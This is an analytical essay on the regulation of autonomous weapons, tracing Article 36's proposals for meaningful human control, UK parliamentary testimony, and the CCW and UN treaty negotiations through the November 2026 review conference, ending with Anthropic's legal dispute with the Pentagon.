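Machine learning makes the question about physical features difficult. Moyes (2019), in *An outline for regulation and national-level questions for analysing policy orientations*, suggested that a weapon might be unacceptably complex if its profile came from machine learning and commanders did not know what it responded to. Horowitz described a weapon of roughly this kind, a loitering munition with an image classifier trained to find Russian tanks. Its user knows that it looks for tanks, but probably no one can list the exact visual patterns that make it strike. The rule would allow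 this weapon if users only need to know the intended target, but it would ban most modern image recognition if they must know the patterns. In 2021 Moyes asked that users be able to give a "meaningful explanation" of the external conditions that trigger force, which does not settle which of these they must know.

### Machines that target people

From 2019, Article 36 also wanted to ban any weapon whose target profile represents a person. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) make the fullest case for this in the podcast *Machines not targeting people*. A sensor registers only a match with its pattern and does not recognise a human being. Moyes regards this as dehumanising for soldiers as well as civilians, so better accuracy would not remove his objection.

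He also argues that a person's legal status in war depends on the situation and can change in a moment. Brehm's *Targeting people* (2019) lists those whom attackers must spare, including people who are unconscious, wounded, sick or shipwrecked and people who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender. Moyes told the House of Lords that even someone with a gun is not automatically a lawful target. A profile fixes that status in advance, although the law requires people to judge it at the time. It may also use age or sex as a sign that someone is a fighter. Moyes said the American drone programme had already tended to count men between 16 and 70 killed near a strike as military casualties.

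Armed forces could try to avoid these problems by using the weapons only where there are no civilians. Minor and colleagues reply that wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there, and that such zones make civilians responsible for getting out of the way even though the law puts the duty to protect them on the attacker.

The moral argument doesn't explain well why the proposed ban leaves out vehicles and buildings with people inside, which other rules would cover. A tank crew killed by a heat-seeking weapon dies with as little human recognition as a soldier on foot, but the ban protects only the soldier. The legal argument explains the distinction better, because a person's status may change from one minute to the next, while a tank usually remains a military object.

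Drawing the line there is also practical because few weapons of this type are in use, apart from anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun can target people by itself, but its maker added a step for human approval because customers asked for one. Moyes thinks a rule this clear could influence even states that refuse to join a treaty. Scharre's history of arms control gives this some support. He told the Future of Life Institute that simple prohibitions tend to last longer, and gave the example of the Second World War, when the European powers maintained their restraint over poison gas but quickly abandoned it over bombing cities.

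### The structure Moyes presented in 2021

At the Vienna conference, Moyes combined these ideas in one structure, which he had first outlined in November 2019. It covers all weapons that use sensors to determine where and when force occurs. States would ban weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control and weapons that target people. For the rest, users would have to understand the weapon and limit the area and duration of its use.

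The parts of the structure have different foundations. Moyes presented the duties on users and the ban on uncontrollable weapons as ways of protecting judgements that the law already requires. He conceded that existing law does not demand the ban on targeting people, and defended it on moral grounds and as a precaution. His evidence to the House of Lords shows how he would classify particular weapons:

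| Weapon | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Missile defence system | Allowed, with duties on the user |
| Harop loitering munition | On the boundary of what is acceptable |
| Weapon that keeps learning its target profile after launch | Banned as uncontrollable |
| Weapon whose area and duration nobody can limit | Banned as uncontrollable |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Banned for targeting people |

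### Questions from the House of Lords

Lord Grocott asked Moyes to name a piece of equipment that he would ban. Moyes was not sure that any existing weapon was plainly uncontrollable, and his only example for the ban on targeting people was the sentry guns on the Korean border, if someone switched them to autonomous use. His proposed bans were therefore mostly preventive. States would give up little by accepting them now, but Moyes could not point to a record of harm, which Scharre had considered a weakness of the whole campaign.

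Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former armed forces minister, asked whether Moyes would still ban a gun that killed invading troops on the border between North and South Korea if North Korea had an identical one. Moyes said he would. He admitted that such a gun could be militarily useful, but said the same was true of the anti-personnel mine. He did not say how South Korea should make up for the disadvantage. South Korea could partly do so by keeping the gun and having a soldier approve each shot, but the defenders would respond more slowly and need more people.

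Lord Sarfraz asked whether AI could make a safer, "smart" landmine. Moyes recalled that the states that banned anti-personnel mines had heard similar arguments for technical improvements and rejected them. When Lord Triesman asked how rules could keep up with technology, Moyes advised against writing any particular kind of AI into the law. A rule that users must understand what will trigger their weapon would still apply when the software changed.

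Britain's "science fiction" definition of autonomous weapons, which required them to understand a commander's intent, illustrated the danger of tying rules to a technology. Moyes complained to the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that such near-human intelligence was a long way off, if possible at all, while simpler weapons were already causing legal and practical problems. He thought the definition had partly shut Britain out of the useful discussion about how much human control to keep.

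By 2023, British policy had moved closer to Moyes's position. According to Minor, the government had supported a joint paper with the United States that defined the weapons as those that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. She objected only to the word "lethal", because death is a possible result of using a weapon, not a feature of it. The government had also ruled out weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". Minor considered this similar to meaningful human control but not detailed enough, and asked ministers to answer the 2019 questions.

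Moyes, who sat on the Ministry of Defence's advisory panel on AI ethics, told the House of Lords that he was not "a million miles away" from British officials in his thinking. However, he wanted to turn that thinking into international law, which Britain still opposed. He expected a treaty within three to five years, and said it would come more slowly if Britain did not help.

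## The treaty talks and the campaign from 2018 to November 2026

Moyes and other disarmament campaigners believe that a weapons ban can work even if the strongest military powers refuse to join. Willing governments would first write a strict treaty, if necessary outside any forum where opponents can block it. They expect the treaty to stigmatize the weapon, so that manufacturers lose buyers and investors, allies object to its use in joint operations, and governments outside the treaty find it harder to use.

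The landmine ban is the main model. In 1996 the CCW's member states could agree only to tighten their restrictions on anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited governments to write a complete ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The United States did not join but hardly used such mines in the following decades. Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions after a CCW review conference failed to act on them in 2006. The United States did not join the resulting treaty either, but the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016.

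Both bans have since come under strain. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that there are new threats of cluster munition procurement and that nuclear-armed states have increased spending on their arsenals. None of those states has joined the 2017 nuclear ban, which a majority in the UN General Assembly launched over their objections.

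By contrast, states agreed to the ban on blinding lasers by consensus within the CCW in 1995, and the major powers joined. They gave up little, because the protocol forbids only lasers designed to blind people permanently and allows range-finders.

Autonomous weapons fit these models imperfectly. A mine or a cluster bomb is an object that inspectors can find and photograph, but autonomy is a way of using a weapon. Two drones may differ only in their software, and the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. That makes it harder to shame a government for breaking a ban. Armies also expect autonomy to become more useful, whereas few had plans that depended on blinding lasers. Moyes's proposed ban on machines that target people is closest to the landmine precedent, because an anti-personnel mine is a device that a person's presence sets off.

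### From the 2018 meetings to the deadlock of 2021

The Group of Governmental Experts met in April 2018, about ten weeks after Moyes's lecture. On the last day, China called for a protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The campaign added China to its list of states in favour of a ban, bringing the total to 26. China's working paper also defined the weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. They had to operate without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what people expected. A loitering munition with an off switch would not qualify.

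At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The group instead agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" and added an eleventh in 2019, and the annual meeting of member states endorsed all eleven that November. The principles confirm that humanitarian law applies and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. The eleventh calls for enough "human-machine interaction" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law, which may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. It mentions the "quality and extent" of the interaction, which is close to Moyes's concern, but sets no minimum.

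In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed minimum rules for autonomous weapons. It recommended that states ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and a way to intervene in time. Moyes had outlined much the same structure in November 2019. The ICRC went further on targets, suggesting that states might allow only objects that are military by nature. This would include a tank but not a bridge that becomes a lawful target only because troops are crossing it. The ICRC also suggested keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present.

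By the end of that year the ICRC saw "increasingly focused and convergent proposals" among states. But at the sixth review conference in December 2021, member states agreed only to continue discussions, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, noted that the new mandate provided ten days of meetings in 2022. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that blocked progress towards binding rules. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, called for a legal response that echoed the conditions behind the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

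### The General Assembly and the experts' text

Supporters of a treaty began to build majorities elsewhere. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. That October, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In December, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views. A second resolution, a year later, led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to countries that had not joined the CCW.

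The Assembly decides by majority, so Russia could not stop these resolutions by voting against them. However, the resolutions did not start treaty negotiations, and most governments still wanted those to take place in the CCW. The CCW's member states had given the expert group until the end of 2026 to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found some common ground on policy but thought progress would need more political will and leadership.

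The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the possible elements in a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. By November 2025, several states had declared in a joint paper published by the CCW (2025) that the text was sufficient to fulfil the group's mandate. According to the ICRC (2025), 39 member states considered it developed enough to be a basis for negotiations. The supporters included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots pointed out, so support for rules was not limited to countries with nothing to lose from them.

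The text's central phrase on human control was "context appropriate human judgment and control", which Al-Monitor (2026) quoted from the draft under discussion in March 2026. It combines "judgment", the word used in American policy, with "control", the word campaigners prefer. It also has the weakness of the American standard, since a government can argue that its context requires very little of either. In the draft, such control is a way to make weapons comply with humanitarian law, but Moyes had argued that compliance alone was not enough.

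The disagreements over wording were substantial. Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants in consultations before the March session complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. Roff and Moyes had included predictability and reliability in the first of the four elements of control they described in 2016. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that don't allow meaningful human control.

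In August the ICRC (2026) said the draft set of elements captured much of the group's discussion and preserved carefully worded compromises, but that a treaty would need several additional critical elements. It still called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged the experts to adopt the complete set. They adopted a report in September after the United States and Russia had weakened it, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. The states that wanted negotiations were still willing to build on the weakened report.

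### What supporters could count on

In October, seven of those states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that a new group negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol the same year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the proposal, which contained no specific prohibitions and would have started negotiations before states settled what the protocol should forbid. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, then offered a slower timetable, with 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028.

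On 29 October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had voted for the Assembly's 2023 resolution, so it had moved further from the majority.

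During the conference itself the campaign published a lower figure in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two numbers measure different things:

| Count | Who produced it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 163 states | Vote in the General Assembly committee | Support for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding |
| 98 states | The campaign's own tally | Support for a legally binding instrument |

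A government that wants voluntary guidelines could join the 163 that voted for the resolution without changing its position. The resolution also asked the CCW to act, so a vote for it did not commit anyone to a treaty outside that forum. The campaign's count of 98 is the better measure of support for a treaty, but it depends on how the campaign interpreted governments' statements. The count had also grown slowly, since Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* had already counted more than 90 after ten years of UN discussions.

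Campaigners also cited public opinion. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The figure does not show how many would still support one if their own army had to give up a weapon that an enemy kept.

By then, the harm was also less hypothetical than when Scharre made that objection in 2018. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cited the deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It separately cited reports linking broader military AI to serious harm to civilians from American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality". Campaigners can use these deployments as evidence, but armies that already use the weapons also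 have more to lose from restrictions.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026 with a procedural dispute over the rights of observers. Russia blocked adoption of the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was mainly over whether and when the European Union could speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used similar tactics in November 2024, when it held up the rules of procedure to restrict observers, so the annual meeting went ahead only informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

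Once the substantive talks began, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The United States and Russia had said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. In the title of a statement issued on Wednesday, *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), the Red Cross urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". The Red Cross was now using Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control", although the experts' draft had used compromise wording.

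Løvold's account shows how the mandate changed as supporters tried to win over the two powers:

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Schialer's plan, 23 October | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or possibly "consider and formulate"; a "protocol", or possibly an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
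| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The change from "protocol" to "instrument" mattered most. A protocol under the CCW binds the states that join it, but an instrument may be only a declaration or a set of guidelines. Supporters had conceded this change before the last round, when Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold blames both powers for weakening the text, but he mentions only Russian objections in his account of the final hours.

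Supporters could have refused the deal. Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". But on the last day Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had co-sponsored the seven-state proposal, said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Russia had little reason to compromise once the majority preferred a weak result to none.

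### Progress or failure

The final mandate gives states until 2028 to produce the instrument. Switzerland, which had presided over the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a foreign ministry statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, praised a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports her remarks alongside much harsher ones from campaigners. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said the decision postponed the problem for two more years, and Stop Killer Robots criticized the "watered-down mandate".

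The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. This judgement carries particular weight because the ICRC had been willing to start from an incomplete draft. Schwarz, who had doubted in 2021 that human control could secure moral responsibility, called the result a "damp squib" and questioned whether the CCW was still a viable place to negotiate.

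The new mandate makes some procedural progress because it asks for the instrument itself, while the old one asked experts to formulate elements of an instrument. But states have not agreed that the instrument will bind anyone or prohibit anything. Either Russia or the United States can block the text in the working group and later block its adoption as a protocol. The conference was a failure for the campaign, which wanted treaty negotiations, although it left a draft and a deadline that supporters can use.

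Some campaigners now want to leave the CCW, as earlier campaigners did over landmines and cluster munitions. In den Bosch had warned in March that countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, according to the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin. A new process could adopt binding rules by majority, so no single country could veto them. It would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel. European governments that have just returned to landmines because they fear Russia may also hesitate to renounce other weapons. Such a treaty would depend heavily on stigma, which is harder to create when outsiders cannot easily tell how a weapon chose its target.

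### Anthropic and the Pentagon

At MIT, Moyes had asked future engineers to consider whether someone might turn their work into a weapon. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to act on that concern by seeking assurances that the US government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026),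 reports that the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In 2016 Roff and Moyes had doubted that responsible design would happen on its own before governments agreed on what control to require. The dispute supports their doubt, because Anthropic had no international rule to cite when it set its own limit, and its largest potential military customer could punish it for asking. Anthropic requested a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.
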